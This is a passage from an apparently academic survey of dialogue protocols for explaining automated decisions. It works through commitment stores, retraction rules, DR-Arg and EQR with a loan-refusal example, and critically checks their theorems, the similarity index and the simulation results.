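One party can also argue from statements in the other's store. In Krabbe's example, Wilma argues that the fine skating weather will hold because the almanac predicts a good season. Bruce replies that the same almanac predicts a storm. When Wilma questions the almanac, Bruce points out that her argument depends on it, so she must accept it or find another argument, and she turns to the weather reports. Suppose the applicant's payslips for the low months list parental pay. The bank used those payslips to show that the income varied,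 so if the applicant cites them as evidence of leave, the bank can't reject them without weakening its own case.

DL3 also restricts repetition and circular reasoning. A player may not state something that is already in both stores. A player who answers a challenge must give a reason that is not itself under challenge, unless that reason follows from other statements the challenger accepts. For example, if the applicant has asked why the risk is high and then why the score is low, the bank can't answer the second question with "because the risk is high".

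The record can also settle who has to defend what. After move 4, *varied* is in both stores, but only the bank has asserted it, so the bank has to support it if asked, perhaps by producing the payslips. The applicant has only conceded it, which in Krabbe's terms means letting the other side use it in an argument, with no duty to supply evidence. If the bank asked the applicant to prove that the income had varied, it would be treating a concession as an assertion, which Krabbe regards as a subtle form of the straw man fallacy. The two columns in the table don't show this difference, but Yamada records assertions and concessions as separate kinds of commitment, with a rule that whoever asserts something also concedes it.

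Designs differ in how many of these uses they support. In DR-Arg, the framework of Vasileiou and colleagues, the store is only a log of what each party has said. In OHAAI's tutorial *Dialogue protocols and explanation*, the store holds whole arguments instead of single statements. In EQR, a party has to defend the statements in its store unless it withdraws them, and may deny a statement only if the other party is committed to it. But EQR's list of locutions has no separate move for withdrawing. If a bank conceded the applicant's denial of *sign*, it would become committed to not *sign*, but the listed effects of conceding don't include removing *sign* from its store.

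### A list of what the person has not understood

Some rules for commitment stores work badly when someone asks "why?" about a statement they already accept. Amgoud and colleagues consider a rule that would stop players from challenging their own commitments, and in DL3 a player who asks "Why P?" loses any commitment to P. Both rules make sense if asking "why?" expresses doubt.

Arioua and Croitoru get around the problem by giving the explainee a different kind of store, which lists the statements that the explainee has asked about and not yet understood. The explainer has an ordinary commitment store. Four rules update the two:

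1. When the explainer asserts φ, φ goes into the explainer's commitments.
2. When the explainee asks for an explanation of φ, φ goes onto the explainee's list.
3. When the explainer explains φ by a set of statements Γ, φ and all of Γ go into the explainer's commitments.
4. When the explainee reports understanding φ, φ comes off the list.

An explanation succeeds if the list is empty at the end, though Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee real understanding. For simplicity, they also don't let the explainee take back a report of having understood. If someone says "I see" and later realises they don't, they can't put the statement back on the list.

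The list also prevents circular explanations, because the explainer may not use any statement on it in an explanation. This rule is too strict if Bex and Walton are right that some circular explanations are informative. In their example of the diabetic's weight gain, someone who asked about each step in turn would never hear the last one, because the weight gain would still be on the list.

At least one rule in this system lacks a public semantics. The explainee may request an explanation only if they don't already have one, and no one can tell from a transcript whether they do.

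Arioua and Croitoru prove that a dialogue of this kind always ends if each statement has finitely many explanations and each explanation contains finitely many statements. They treat the dialogue as a tree, with each reply attached to the move it answers. Each move can then have only finitely many replies. No branch can go on forever either, because the players may not repeat a reply or revoke a report of understanding, and the explainer has only finitely many explanations to give.

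The length of the dialogue is also bounded. Let D be the length of the longest chain of statements that starts from the explanandum, with each statement helping to explain the one before. If there are k explanations and each contains k statements, the dialogue takes at most on the order of k^D steps. For k = 3 and D = 5, k^D is 243. The stores grow much more slowly. In the worst case, where the explainee asks about everything and understands none of the answers, each store grows to the size of the explainer's whole stock of explanations. Memory is therefore not much of a constraint, but a person would probably give up long before the dialogue reached its maximum length.

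The system allows for an explainee who disagrees, but the proofs don't cover this case. In the paper's example, the explainer says why coal is black. If the explainee doubts a claim about the age of the Earth, the two can shift to arguing about that claim. The explainer's commitments carry over into the argument, and the explainee also gets a commitment store, which persists through any later arguments. Arioua and Croitoru left the effect of such shifts on termination and store size for future work.

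The way they score these arguments is also questionable. If the explainer wins, the disputed statement comes off the list of things not understood, and if the explainer loses, it stays on the list and the explanation counts as a failure. But an applicant who defeated *sign* with the employer's letter might understand the bank's reasoning, and one who lost the argument might still be confused.

### Taking a statement back

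Krabbe points out that a dispute can end successfully only if one side retracts its claim or the other retracts its doubts. But retraction can also ruin a discussion. A player might agree that a witness is trustworthy, hear the conclusion that follows, and then say that perhaps the witness isn't trustworthy after all. In one of Hamblin's systems, both players could do this indefinitely.

Krabbe's remedy permits most retractions but attaches consequences to them. A speaker who withdraws a premise also loses the other premises that worked together with it and any reasons the speaker gave for it. At move 8, the bank would therefore lose *varied* as a reason as well as *sign*. It would keep an independent reason, such as a short credit history. The rule originally ignored this case, and Krabbe credits a comment by Chris Reed for the correction. The bank wouldn't have to justify withdrawing *sign*,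 since a party that drops its own assertion is giving in.

Krabbe divides concessions by how hard they are to withdraw. A player can take back a free concession without giving a reason, at least in a fairly relaxed discussion. Withdrawing a presumption requires a reason. If both sides have been presuming that the payslips are genuine, the bank can't stop presuming this just because the payslips become inconvenient. Other concessions are fixed for the whole dialogue. These can include a deeper commitment that a player already had and the other player brings to light. For example, the applicant could try to hold the bank to a promise in its published policy not to penalise parental leave.

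There is a good case for giving the applicant more freedom to retract than the bank, because the bank's system can work out the consequences of a statement before making it. An applicant might say yes to *varied* and then to *sign* without seeing where the questions were leading. In the system Krabbe describes, anyone who concedes all the premises of an argument must either concede its conclusion or withdraw a premise. If the rules prohibited withdrawal, that applicant would have to accept the refusal.

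In the argumentative exchanges of Rago and colleagues, the parties add arguments to a shared graph and can't withdraw them. This keeps the record simple, but an applicant who got a date wrong can't remove the mistake. Krabbe would ban retractions only in short, strict stretches of a more permissive dialogue. If the parties reach a stalemate over whether one side's position implies some claim, they debate just that claim without retractions. A player who loses must concede the claim, and can withdraw that concession later only by also withdrawing one of the concessions that the other side used to win.

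Even when the rules allow retraction, a program has to apply it throughout the dialogue. Amgoud and colleagues give an example in which a player uses the same premise in two places, withdraws it in one, and may still defend it in the other. The bank might drop *sign* as a reason for refusing but still use it as a reason for demanding a guarantor. They suggest either letting players support only statements they are still committed to, or barring them from returning to a statement they have retracted. The second fix seems too strict, because the bank would have good reason to reinstate *sign* if the employer's letter turned out to be a forgery.

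Retraction doesn't always remove a commitment, either. Yamada proposes that a speaker who withdraws an assertion should have the commitments they would have had if they had never made it. If the applicant withdrew *leave* but stood by other statements that together implied it, they would still be committed to *leave*. Yamada found withdrawal much harder to capture in logic than assertion and could not give a complete set of axioms for it.

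Some systems also prohibit challenges to certain statements. In DL3 these statements are principles of logic, and *Dialethic Dialogue* shows that two logicians who disagree about such a principle can hardly begin to debate it. If a bank gave *sign* the same protection, the applicant would have no way to dispute it.

### When the person says nothing

Under the rules in the first table, a statement enters only the speaker's store. DL3 puts it into both stores, on the reasoning that people mostly believe what others tell them. It stays in the listener's store unless the listener denies, challenges or withdraws it. When a player answers a challenge with a reason, the reason and its link to the conclusion also go into both stores. The applicant would therefore be committed to *varied* and *sign* immediately after move 3, and could remove *sign* only by objecting.

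Treating silence as agreement might be reasonable between colleagues, but it's a bad rule for someone reading a bank's reasons on a screen. They may have missed or not understood a reason, or may be dealing with another objection first. Requiring an explicit concession avoids this, but the conversation could become tedious if the bank had to ask for agreement at every step. As a compromise, the bank could ask only about the premises it wants to build on.

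Madumal and colleagues didn't try to recover commitments from real conversations. Anyone who did would also have to decide whether silence counts as acceptance, because the transcript wouldn't show it. A program could then work out the commitment stores from a labelled transcript and a set of update rules.

### Holding a machine to its words

Castagna and colleagues suggest combining EQR with a language model. A separate program could then keep the store and reject any draft reply that contradicts it. Deciding what a fluent sentence commits the bank to would be harder. "We look for a stable income" might mean that variation in income always counts against an applicant, or only that the bank takes it into account. The program could have the model restate its reply as one of the statements in the store, and show the applicant that restatement before recording it.

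None of this ensures that the bank's statements describe how it reached the decision. Suppose the lending model refused the applicant because of their postcode, while the dialogue system gave income variation as the reason. Hamblin's rules would still commit the bank to *sign*, since the contents of the store don't depend on private beliefs or hidden calculations. Even if the applicant defeated *sign* and made the bank retract it, the lending model would still refuse the application.

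Walton and Krabbe's notion of commitment is more demanding. If asserting *sign* commits the bank to a course of action, retracting *sign* could reasonably require the bank to stop counting such variation against this applicant. The bank could show it had done so by rerunning the application without the variation. If the result was still a refusal, the applicant would have grounds to ask what else the model had used.

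## Rules for who may speak and when the dialogue stops

A commitment store records what the bank and the applicant have said, while the protocol determines whose turn it is, whether the applicant may object again, and when the bank may stop answering. According to Mirsky and colleagues, a dialogue protocol specifies the permitted moves, the commitments, what counts as relevant, and when the exchange ends.

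DR-Arg, a framework by Vasileiou and colleagues, is a good protocol to examine closely. It has only four locutions, its rules fit in a small table, and it was published with a worked example, two theorems and a set of simulations.

### Model reconciliation

DR-Arg extends model reconciliation, a one-shot method that *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced for planners. Earlier planners had mostly explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task, which helps only a listener who shares that model. In model reconciliation, an explanation is a set of changes to the listener's model, chosen so that the planner's plan is also the best one in the changed model.

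Their example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives anywhere, or it may topple. To move a block, it plans to pick the block up, tuck, drive and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem expects the same plan without the tuck. The robot's model contains three facts that the person's model lacks: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The shortest adequate explanation mentions only the first, since anyone who knows it will plan to tuck before driving.

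However, if the person later learns that the torso has to be down without learning that tucking lowers it, the robot's plan will look wrong again because it seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning more about the robot's model can't undo it in this way. Monotonic explanations have to include more detail.

Each change must agree with the robot's model, so the person's model moves towards the robot's, which stays fixed. This is fine when the robot is right that it will fall over. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might instead negotiate, even over the robot's model, but they leave that to later dialogue.

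Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues restate the method in logic in *A Logic-based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*. In their model, each party holds a set of logical statements, called its knowledge base. If the machine's knowledge base entails a claim and the person's does not, an explanation is a set of the machine's statements that entails the claim and, when added to the person's knowledge base, makes it entail the claim too. If the new statements contradict something the person holds, the framework removes the person's statement.

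In the loan example, this method has the drawback of explaining the refusal by removing the applicant's objection to it. Suppose the bank holds *varied*, *sign* and "if *varied* and *sign*, then *refuse*", while the applicant holds *varied*, *leave* and "if *leave*, then not *sign*". The method adds *sign* and the bank's rule to the applicant's knowledge base. To keep the knowledge base consistent, it must then delete either *leave* or the applicant's rule.

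The method also assumes that the machine knows the person's model in advance. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, because nobody wants to describe their whole model of a task. In *On Model Reconciliation*, Dung and Son (2022) avoided the assumption by using a dialogue in which the robot proposes a plan with some corrections to the person's model. (Ho Tuan Dung is not the Dung who introduced argumentation frameworks.) The person can accept, point out a redundant correction, say why the plan won't work, or offer a shorter plan. Their system handles only planning problems, whereas DR-Arg handles any claim expressible in propositional logic, the logic of whole statements combined using "and", "or", "not" and "if".

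### The legal moves

The explainer has a knowledge base R and the explainee has a knowledge base E, and neither party can see the other's. Vasileiou and colleagues define E as the explainee's approximation of what the explainer knows, rather than what the explainee believes. E can be empty.

An argument in DR-Arg is a pair ⟨Γ, φ⟩, where Γ is a set of premises and φ is the claim. The premises must come from the speaker's available statements, be consistent, and entail the claim. No smaller subset of them may entail it. Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their premises can't all be true together.

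The explainee opens by querying the decision, and the parties then alternate, one move each. After the opening, these conditions apply:

| Move | Who may make it | When it is legal |
|---|---|---|
| Query γ | Explainee | γ is a premise of an argument the explainer has given, the explainee has not queried it before, and E does not entail it |
| Support γ | Explainer | The explainee queried γ in the previous move, and R supplies an argument for γ that the explainer has not used |
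| Refute γ | Either | γ is a premise or claim of an argument the other party has given, and the speaker can build an unused counterargument to it |
| Understand | Either | The speaker has no other legal move |

To build a refutation, a speaker may combine their own knowledge base with anything in the other party's commitment store. Every move adds an entry to the speaker's commitment store, including the move's argument if it has one, and no move deletes anything. The dialogue ends when the explainee says "understand".

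Several moves may be legal at once, so each party also needs a strategy. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the explainee refutes if possible, queries if not, and says "understand" if neither move is available. The explainer supports if possible, refutes if not, and says "understand" if neither move is available. When several arguments would work, each party uses the one with the fewest premises first.

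DR-Arg's query rule depends on E, which is private, so the protocol lacks public semantics and an outsider cannot check every move from a transcript.

### An example in nine moves

The published example uses bare letters. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the knowledge bases are:

```
R = { a, b, a∧b→c, d, d→¬e, f, f→d }
E = { e, e→¬c, g, g∧a→¬f }
```

R entails c, and E entails ¬c. The letters could stand for anything, but they fit the loan dispute if one reads them like this:

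- *a*: the applicant's income varied a lot last year
- *b*: such variation means an unreliable income
- *c*: the bank should refuse the loan
- *d*: the applicant worked all year
- *e*: the applicant was on parental leave
- *f*: the bank's file is complete
- *g*: the file gives no reason for the change in pay

The rule f→d means that if the file is complete, the applicant worked all year, because the file lists no leave. The rule g∧a→¬f means that if pay varied and the file gives no reason for it, the file is incomplete.

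| | Move | Premises used | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explainee queries c | none | Why should you refuse? |
| 2 | Explainer supports c | a, b, a∧b→c | Your income varied a lot, which makes it unreliable |
| 3 | Explainee refutes c | e, e→¬c | I was on parental leave, so you should not refuse |
| 4 | Explainer refutes e | d, d→¬e | You worked all year, so you were not on leave |
| 5 | Explainee queries d | none | Why do you think I worked all year? |
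| 6 | Explainer supports d | f, f→d | Our file is complete, and it lists no leave |
| 7 | Explainee refutes f | g, a, g∧a→¬f | Your file doesn't say why my pay changed, so it is incomplete |
| 8 | Explainer understands | none | |
| 9 | Explainee understands | none | |

In move 7, the applicant takes *a* from the bank's store and uses it against the bank's file.

Vasileiou and colleagues compare this with a persuasion dialogue and an information-seeking dialogue about the same claim, both built on an older protocol. In the persuasion dialogue, the bank asserts c, the applicant asserts ¬c, and the bank fails to persuade the applicant. In the information-seeking dialogue, the applicant receives the premises of move 2 and accepts them one by one, but cannot mention the leave.

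### Where the example breaks the rules

Move 9 is illegal under the conditions in the first table. The applicant may say "understand" only when no query or refutation remains, but could still query *a*, *b* or *f*, because the bank has used each as a premise, the applicant has queried none of them, and E entails none of them. The query about *b* matters most for the loan, because *b* is the bank's claim that variation means an unreliable income, but the dialogue ends without it.

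Asking wouldn't have helped much, because the only argument for *b* that the bank can build from R is ⟨{b}, b⟩, which meets every condition in the definition of an argument. The bank would be telling the applicant that such variation means an unreliable income because it does. In their paper on the one-shot method, Vasileiou and colleagues compare such trivial explanations to a parent's "because I said so". The preference for short arguments makes them more likely. In move 6, the bank used two premises to support *d*, the claim that the applicant worked all year. But *d* is itself in R, so by the stated preference the bank should have used ⟨{d}, d⟩, which has only one premise.

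Move 8 is also illegal, because the bank could have refuted *g*. The bank holds *a* and *f*, which together with the applicant's latest statement, g∧a→¬f, entail ¬g. In the loan case, the bank would reason that its file is complete and the pay varied, so by the applicant's rule the file must give a reason for the change. Anyone could check whether it does by opening the file.

The same trick works very widely. If the applicant's premises together entail that one of the bank's premises is false, then that premise, combined with all but one of the applicant's, entails that the remaining one is false. In the simpler version of the dispute, the applicant refutes *sign* with *leave* and "if *leave*, then not *sign*". The bank can reply that *sign* is true, that it would be false if the applicant had been on leave, and that the applicant was therefore not on leave. This reply is logically valid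 and legal in DR-Arg. It is also compulsory, because the bank may not say "understand" while it has a refutation left.

The applicant can use the trick too. At move 5, the applicant could have refuted *d* with *e* and the bank's own d→¬e. A player who always refutes before querying would have done so, and the bank might then have mentioned its file later or not at all.

A more charitable reading is possible, because Vasileiou and colleagues also describe the dialogue as ending when the explainee "cannot generate" further queries or counterarguments. This could mean that the person has run out of ideas, even though the rules would allow more. That reading would make move 9 legal, and it describes real people better. But the legality of "understand" would then depend on what the person can think of, and a program that followed the table would produce a longer conversation than the printed one.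 Anyone building the system has to pick one reading, and should probably also ban arguments whose only premise is their claim.

### Why the dialogue must end

The first theorem states that every DR-Arg dialogue terminates. The proof has two parts.

The first part shows that neither player can continue the dialogue forever. Both knowledge bases are finite, so the players can make only finitely many different queries and arguments. The explainee may not query the same statement twice, and neither player may reuse an argument. The explainer can say "understand" more than once, but the dialogue still ends because each of the explainee's turns uses up one of a finite number of queries and refutations.

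The second part shows that each participant always has a legal move on their turn. If the explainee has no legal query or refutation, "understand" is legal by definition and ends the dialogue. If the explainer has no legal support or refutation, "understand" is also legal by definition, and the turn passes back to the explainee.

The first part also requires that two arguments with the same premises and logically equivalent claims count as one. Otherwise the number of arguments would be infinite, because a finite set of premises entails infinitely many differently worded claims. This requirement is easy to stipulate. In the example, each refutation claims the negation of the statement it attacks.

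The result also covers dialogues in which the explainee disputes something, which Arioua and Croitoru's termination proof left out. Its weakness is that a finite dialogue can still be very long. A set of n statements has 2ⁿ subsets, so even the 11 statements in the example allow 2,048 candidate sets of premises, though few of them form arguments.

The rule that guarantees the dialogue will end also prevents the applicant from ending it early. Even an applicant who is tired or satisfied may not say "understand" while any legal query remains, and the protocol has no other move for leaving. In the version that Vasileiou and colleagues tried with people, participants could stop when they liked. The theorem still holds with this change, since letting a player stop sooner can't make a dialogue longer.

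### Why every finished dialogue counts as a success

According to the second theorem, every terminated DR-Arg dialogue is successful. Whether this is a strong result about explanation depends on what "successful" means.

After the dialogue, the premises of the explainer's arguments are added to the explainee's knowledge base, E, starting with the most recent. If these premises contradict something in E, a minimal set of E's original statements is removed, and the explainer's premises are always kept. The dialogue is successful if, after some of the explainer's arguments are added in this way, E entails everything the explainee asked about, which in the example is c and d.

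The proof relies on the explainer's knowledge base entailing the decision, which means an argument for the decision exists. The explainer has put such arguments forward, so adding their premises to E, all of them in the worst case, makes E entail the decision.

One step of the proof relies on every argument in the explainer's store coming from R, but the explainer may use the explainee's statements in a refutation, and some of these statements may contradict R. Adding only the arguments that the explainer gave in reply to queries repairs this step. Under the stated strategy, every query gets such a reply, and the premises of these replies all come from R, which is consistent.

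So the theorem holds, but it would also hold for a dialogue with no exchange of objections. In the example, the bank's answer in move 2 already contains a, b and a∧b→c. Adding these to E and deleting *e* makes E entail c. The applicant's objection and everything after it contribute nothing to success on the opening question. A one-shot explanation also succeeds in this sense, because the definition of model reconciliation requires it to, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a dialogue.

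Here is the applicant's knowledge base after the published update:

```
{ e→¬c, g, f, f→d, d, d→¬e, a, b, a∧b→c }
```

This is absurd as a description of the applicant's beliefs. It would mean that the applicant no longer believes they were on parental leave and now believes that they worked all year and that the bank's file is complete, even though they had objected to the file in move 7 and the bank had not replied.

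Vasileiou and colleagues would answer that E contains what the applicant thinks the bank knows, not the applicant's own beliefs, so copying the bank's statements into it does no harm. On this reading, the applicant has learned that the bank thinks they worked all year, which is true and useful. But then the theorem shows little more than that people who take in everything the bank says will know what the bank says. The refutations also become hard to explain, because an applicant who says "I was on parental leave" is reporting something about their own life, not guessing what is in the bank's file.

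*Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) uses a stricter definition of success, based on argumentation semantics, the rules for deciding which arguments in a conflicting set are acceptable. Even a finished dialogue about a claim succeeds only if the claim is acceptable given the arguments against it.

Agreement isn't a reliable sign of understanding either. In an example from Dung and Son, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The person thinks the robot could stack b on a straight away. The robot points out that it must be holding b first, and then that it can't pick b up while something is on top of it. The person agrees with the robot's four-step plan and the dialogue ends. But the person still has a wrong idea of when the robot can unstack blocks, and neither side has noticed because the mistake doesn't affect this plan.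 A puzzle with the blocks arranged differently would expose it. Similarly, an applicant could accept a refusal this year and still misjudge how the bank would assess next year's payslips.

People also seem to revise their beliefs differently from the update rule. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people everyday general rules and facts, followed by information that conflicted with them. One rule was that worried people find it difficult to concentrate. When 62 participants had to explain the conflicts, 83% of the classifiable explanations changed or rejected a general rule, and 17% rejected a particular fact. Typically, people thought of an exception, such as someone with good ways of coping. In another experiment, with 60 participants and rules broken down into specific cases, 67% of revisions changed more statements than consistency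 required. On the simplest problems, where one change was enough, people made 2.14 on average.

Participants in these experiments differed from someone disputing a refusal, because they had no stake in the answer and the design led them to accept the new information. Still, the repair they usually made is the one required in the loan case. An applicant who knows about the leave and hears that variation means an unreliable income would most naturally conclude that this is true except during leave. DR-Arg's update can't reach that conclusion, because it only deletes whole statements and never edits the explainer's statements.

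### Measuring understanding by similarity

Since the theorem makes every finished dialogue a success, it can't tell a good one from a bad one. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore approximate understanding by how similar E has become to R. Let L(E) and L(R) be the single facts that each knowledge base entails, such as a or ¬e, and let w be a weight between 0 and 1. The index is:

```
Σ = w · 2|E ∩ R| / (|E| + |R|)
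  + (1 − w) · 2|L(E) ∩ L(R)| / (|L(E)| + |L(R)|)
```

The first term compares the statements themselves, and the second compares what follows from them. Both range from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a perfect match). Vasileiou and colleagues set w to 0.5.

In the example, R has seven statements and entails six single facts: a, b, c, d, ¬e and f. Before the dialogue, E shares no statements or entailed facts with R, so Σ is 0. The updated E has nine statements, including all seven from R, and entails R's six facts plus g. Σ is now 0.5 · 14/16 + 0.5 · 12/13, or about 0.90.

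The one-shot method adds a, b and a∧b→c and deletes e, which leaves E with six statements, three of them from R. The score of 0.50 that Vasileiou and colleagues give this seems to be an error. The updated E entails c and still contains e→¬c, so it also entails ¬e, as does R. With ¬e included, the two knowledge bases entail six facts each and share four.

| | Statements shared | Single facts shared | Σ |
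|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the one-shot explanation, as printed | 3, giving 6/13 | 3, giving 6/11 | 0.50 |
| After the one-shot explanation, recomputed | 3, giving 6/13 | 4, giving 8/12 | 0.56 |
| After the dialogue | 7, giving 14/16 | 6, giving 12/13 | 0.90 |

The correction is small, and the dialogue still scores much higher. The one-shot explanation even creates a new disagreement. Once E contains *a*, the applicant's rule g∧a→¬f applies, so E now entails that the bank's file is incomplete.

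A bigger problem is that the explainer scores higher on the index by passing on as much as possible. All seven statements in R are also in E by the end of the update. Vasileiou and colleagues note in their paper on the one-shot method that the machine's entire knowledge base also counts as an explanation. A bank that sent the applicant all of R in a single letter would therefore score 0.90 too, without any dialogue.

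The order of the update also affects the score. The update begins with the latest argument, so it adds everything else before it reaches the answer to the opening question. If it began with the earliest argument, it could stop after moves 2 and 4, which are enough to make E entail both c and d. The score would then be about 0.7.

### Simulated dialogues

Vasileiou and colleagues also ran DR-Arg between two programs, using randomly generated knowledge bases in 16 sizes from 200 to 800,000. They filled the explainee's knowledge base, E, partly with statements that conflicted with the explainer's, R, and took the rest from R. They tested four levels of conflict from 0.2 to 0.8. Each dialogue began with a claim that R entailed and E did not. For each of the 64 combinations of size and conflict level, they averaged the rise in Σ over five runs.

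For comparison, they used the one-shot solver that Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020) describe in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*. Some of the results were:

| Size | Conflict | Moves | Time | Rise in Σ, dialogue | Rise in Σ, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 21 | 0.05 s | 11.50% | 9.00% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.50 s | 0.53% | 0.83% |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 21.70 s | 0.10% | 0.75% |
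| 20,000 | 0.8 | 9 | 21.70 s | 2.49% | 0.07% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 402 | 739.20 s | 38.00% | 21.92% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 556 | 862.70 s | 67.60% | 37.76% |

Vasileiou and colleagues write that the dialogue "consistently outperformed" the one-shot method, and it did so in 62 of the 64 combinations. The exceptions are the second and third rows, where the dialogues were short and conveyed little information.

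The comparison favours the dialogue because the one-shot solver looks for the smallest update that makes the person's knowledge base entail the claim, and the index scores smaller updates lower. The reported link between more updates and a higher score is unsurprising, since each update copies more of R into E. A fairer baseline would be a one-shot explanation with as many statements as the dialogue passed on. The index also doesn't measure DR-Arg's clearest advantage, which is that it doesn't need to know E in advance.

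The simulations are more informative about the time and effort a dialogue requires. The largest dialogues came close to the 900-second time limit, which covers only the computing needed to find arguments, not reading or typing. In a dialogue of 556 moves, the applicant would have to make 278. A person might manage 21 moves or fewer, but in every combination where the average length was that short, the dialogue's advantage over the one-shot method was less than 3 percentage points.

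## How the outcome is judged

A DR-Arg dialogue counts as a success whenever it finishes. A dialogue in EQR, the protocol of Castagna and colleagues, can instead end in a win, a loss or a draw, and the result is meant to depend on which arguments remain undefeated.

### Winning, losing and drawing

In EQR, the explainer moves first and states the claim to be explained. The explainee has to reply with an objection or a question, because accepting the claim would make a dialogue unnecessary. The two then take turns. Each speaker starts by conceding or rejecting the other side's last move, or by answering it if it was a question. A speaker who didn't answer a question then makes one new objection or asks one new question.

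A relevance rule keeps the dialogue on topic. The explainer must end each turn with no unanswered argument attacking the opening claim, either directly or through a chain of other arguments, and the explainee must end each turn with at least one. The applicant therefore can't use a turn for an irrelevant complaint, such as one about the bank's opening hours. A second rule, which applies only to the explainee, forbids repeating an objection that the explainer has already countered, since otherwise the dialogue could go on forever.

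The dialogue ends when one side has no objection, question or answer left. That side must concede or reject the last move and then leave. Conceding means losing, and rejecting means a draw. With the four arguments from the first graph of the loan dispute, the game goes like this:

| Turn | Move |
|---|---|
| 1 | The bank states A: the income varied a lot, so it is unreliable and the bank should refuse |
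| 2 | The applicant denies A with B: the variation came from parental leave, which is over |
| 3 | The bank rejects B and denies it with C: the application mentions no leave |
| 4 | The applicant rejects C and denies it with D: the employer's letter confirms the leave |
| 5 | The bank has no answer to D, concedes it and leaves, so the applicant wins |

The burden of proof is on the explainer. The applicant needs to raise only one doubt that the bank can't answer, and doesn't have to show that the income is reliable. In Castagna and colleagues' weather example, the explainee wins by calling Channel 717 unreliable, but it may still rain. An applicant who defeats A may still be a poor risk for another reason.

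A draw is meant to record a disagreement in which both positions are defensible. For example, in the earlier conflict between A and the applicant's argument from five years of steady income (F), {A} and {F} are both admissible. The bank can answer F by repeating A, but the applicant may not repeat F. If the applicant rejects the bank's answer and leaves, the result is a draw, which Castagna and colleagues call a rational disagreement. They suggest that a further inquiry could settle it by adjusting the parties' preferences.

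In EQR, an attack fails if its target is strictly preferred to the attacker. If last year's pay counts for more than the five years before it, A defeats F and F no longer defeats A. A bank that sets this ranking itself can turn a draw into a win without offering any new evidence.

The rules for ending the game also have a loophole. In turn 5, the bank could reject D instead of conceding it and get a draw, even though it has no argument against the employer's letter. Castagna and colleagues explain that a rejection implies equally preferred arguments on both sides, but their formal rules don't require this. The system should allow a final rejection only if the speaker has an argument that successfully attacks the one they are rejecting.

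### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem states that the explainer wins or draws a finished dialogue if and only if the opening argument belongs to an admissible set, meaning a set of arguments that don't attack one another and that counterattack every attacker. The proof is a sketch in two halves. To follow both on the loan, it helps to add one more argument:

- **E.** The applicant's pay has not gone back up since the leave ended, so the leave can't explain all of the variation.

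E attacks B, and nothing attacks E:

```
D → C → B → A
        ↑
        E
```

The set {A, E} is admissible, because B is the only attacker of A and E attacks B.

The first half of the proof aims to show that if the bank wins, its arguments form an admissible set in the graph. Suppose the bank answers B with E, and the applicant runs out of replies and concedes. The bank's arguments are then A and E. Because of the relevance rule, the bank has answered every attack on A, so this set counterattacks its attackers. The set must also have no internal conflict, and the proof assumes that the explainee would have pointed one out. A real applicant might not notice that one of the bank's answers relied on its file being complete and another on the file having gaps, and the bank would then win with a set that isn't admissible.

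A missing objection causes the same problem. If the applicant doesn't think to ask the employer for a letter and the bank doesn't mention E, the dialogue stops at C and the bank wins. The set {A, C} is admissible among the three arguments stated, but it is no longer admissible when D is added. The win shows only that the bank could answer the objections this applicant thought of.

The second half goes from the graph to the outcome. If A belongs to an admissible set, the bank can always answer an objection with a member of that set. Against B, it plays E. This shows that the bank *can* win or draw, which is weaker than the theorem, because a bank that answers B with C will then face D and have no reply. The obvious remedy is to concede D and attack B again with E. EQR's list of moves allows this, but the relevance rule as written blocks it because D is still unanswered at the end of a chain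 that leads to A, so the bank would lose even though its refusal was defensible.

How much the theorem establishes therefore depends on which arguments the graph contains. If the graph contains only what the parties said, the theorem shows little more than who spoke last. If it contains every argument relevant to the loan, we could use the theorem to judge the merits of the refusal, but only when both sides have stated all the arguments that matter and the bank has chosen its replies well.

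Castagna and colleagues also treat a question as an argument that attacks what it asks about, and an answer as an argument that attacks the question. If the applicant asks "Why does variation mean an unreliable income?", A is under attack until the bank replies. This fits the burden of proof, since a bank with no answer loses. But the graph records only that the bank replied, not how good the reply was, so an empty reply such as "Because it does" removes the attack just as well as ten years of repayment records would. Requests for clarification, such as asking what "varied a lot" means, also count as attacks.

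### Whether a win means the person understood

A second theorem states that any dialogue the explainer wins has four desirable properties: it is exhaustive, is selective, transfers understanding, and suits its context. The proof depends mostly on how Castagna and colleagues interpret these terms.

Under one definition, an explanation is exhaustive if it covers every aspect of what the system has done, is doing and will do next. The accompanying proof, however, shows only that the explainer answers every point the explainee raises. An applicant who never asks about their credit history will hear nothing about it, even if it counted heavily against them.

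A selective explanation gives only the relevant causes. Castagna and colleagues argue that the admissible set is the minimum needed to justify the opening claim, but the definition of an admissible set doesn't require it to be minimal. For example, {A, D, E} is also admissible, although the bank gains nothing from including the employer's letter. Another problem is that the set contains reasons someone gave in the dialogue, which may differ from the causes of the refusal.

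The argument for understanding is the weakest of the four. It is that the parties share a common understanding because they agreed beforehand on the state of the world, the language and the logic. They would have agreed on these even if the bank had lost or nobody had said anything. EQR has no examination like Bex and Walton's, so an applicant could concede the last point without having understood the refusal.

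The claim about context is stronger because the explainee chooses what to question, so two applicants with different worries will get different explanations. But this only helps applicants who know what to ask. Castagna and colleagues say user studies should still test the quality of the explanations.

### Stricter standards than a draw

EQR is lenient towards the explainer in one respect. In the dispute over the five steady years, the bank gets a draw although the applicant's position is just as defensible as its own. Ho and Schlobach's *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* offers a way to require more of the explainer. It starts from a collection of facts that may contradict one another and considers its maximal consistent subsets, which are the consistent sets to which no other fact from the collection can be added without creating a contradiction.

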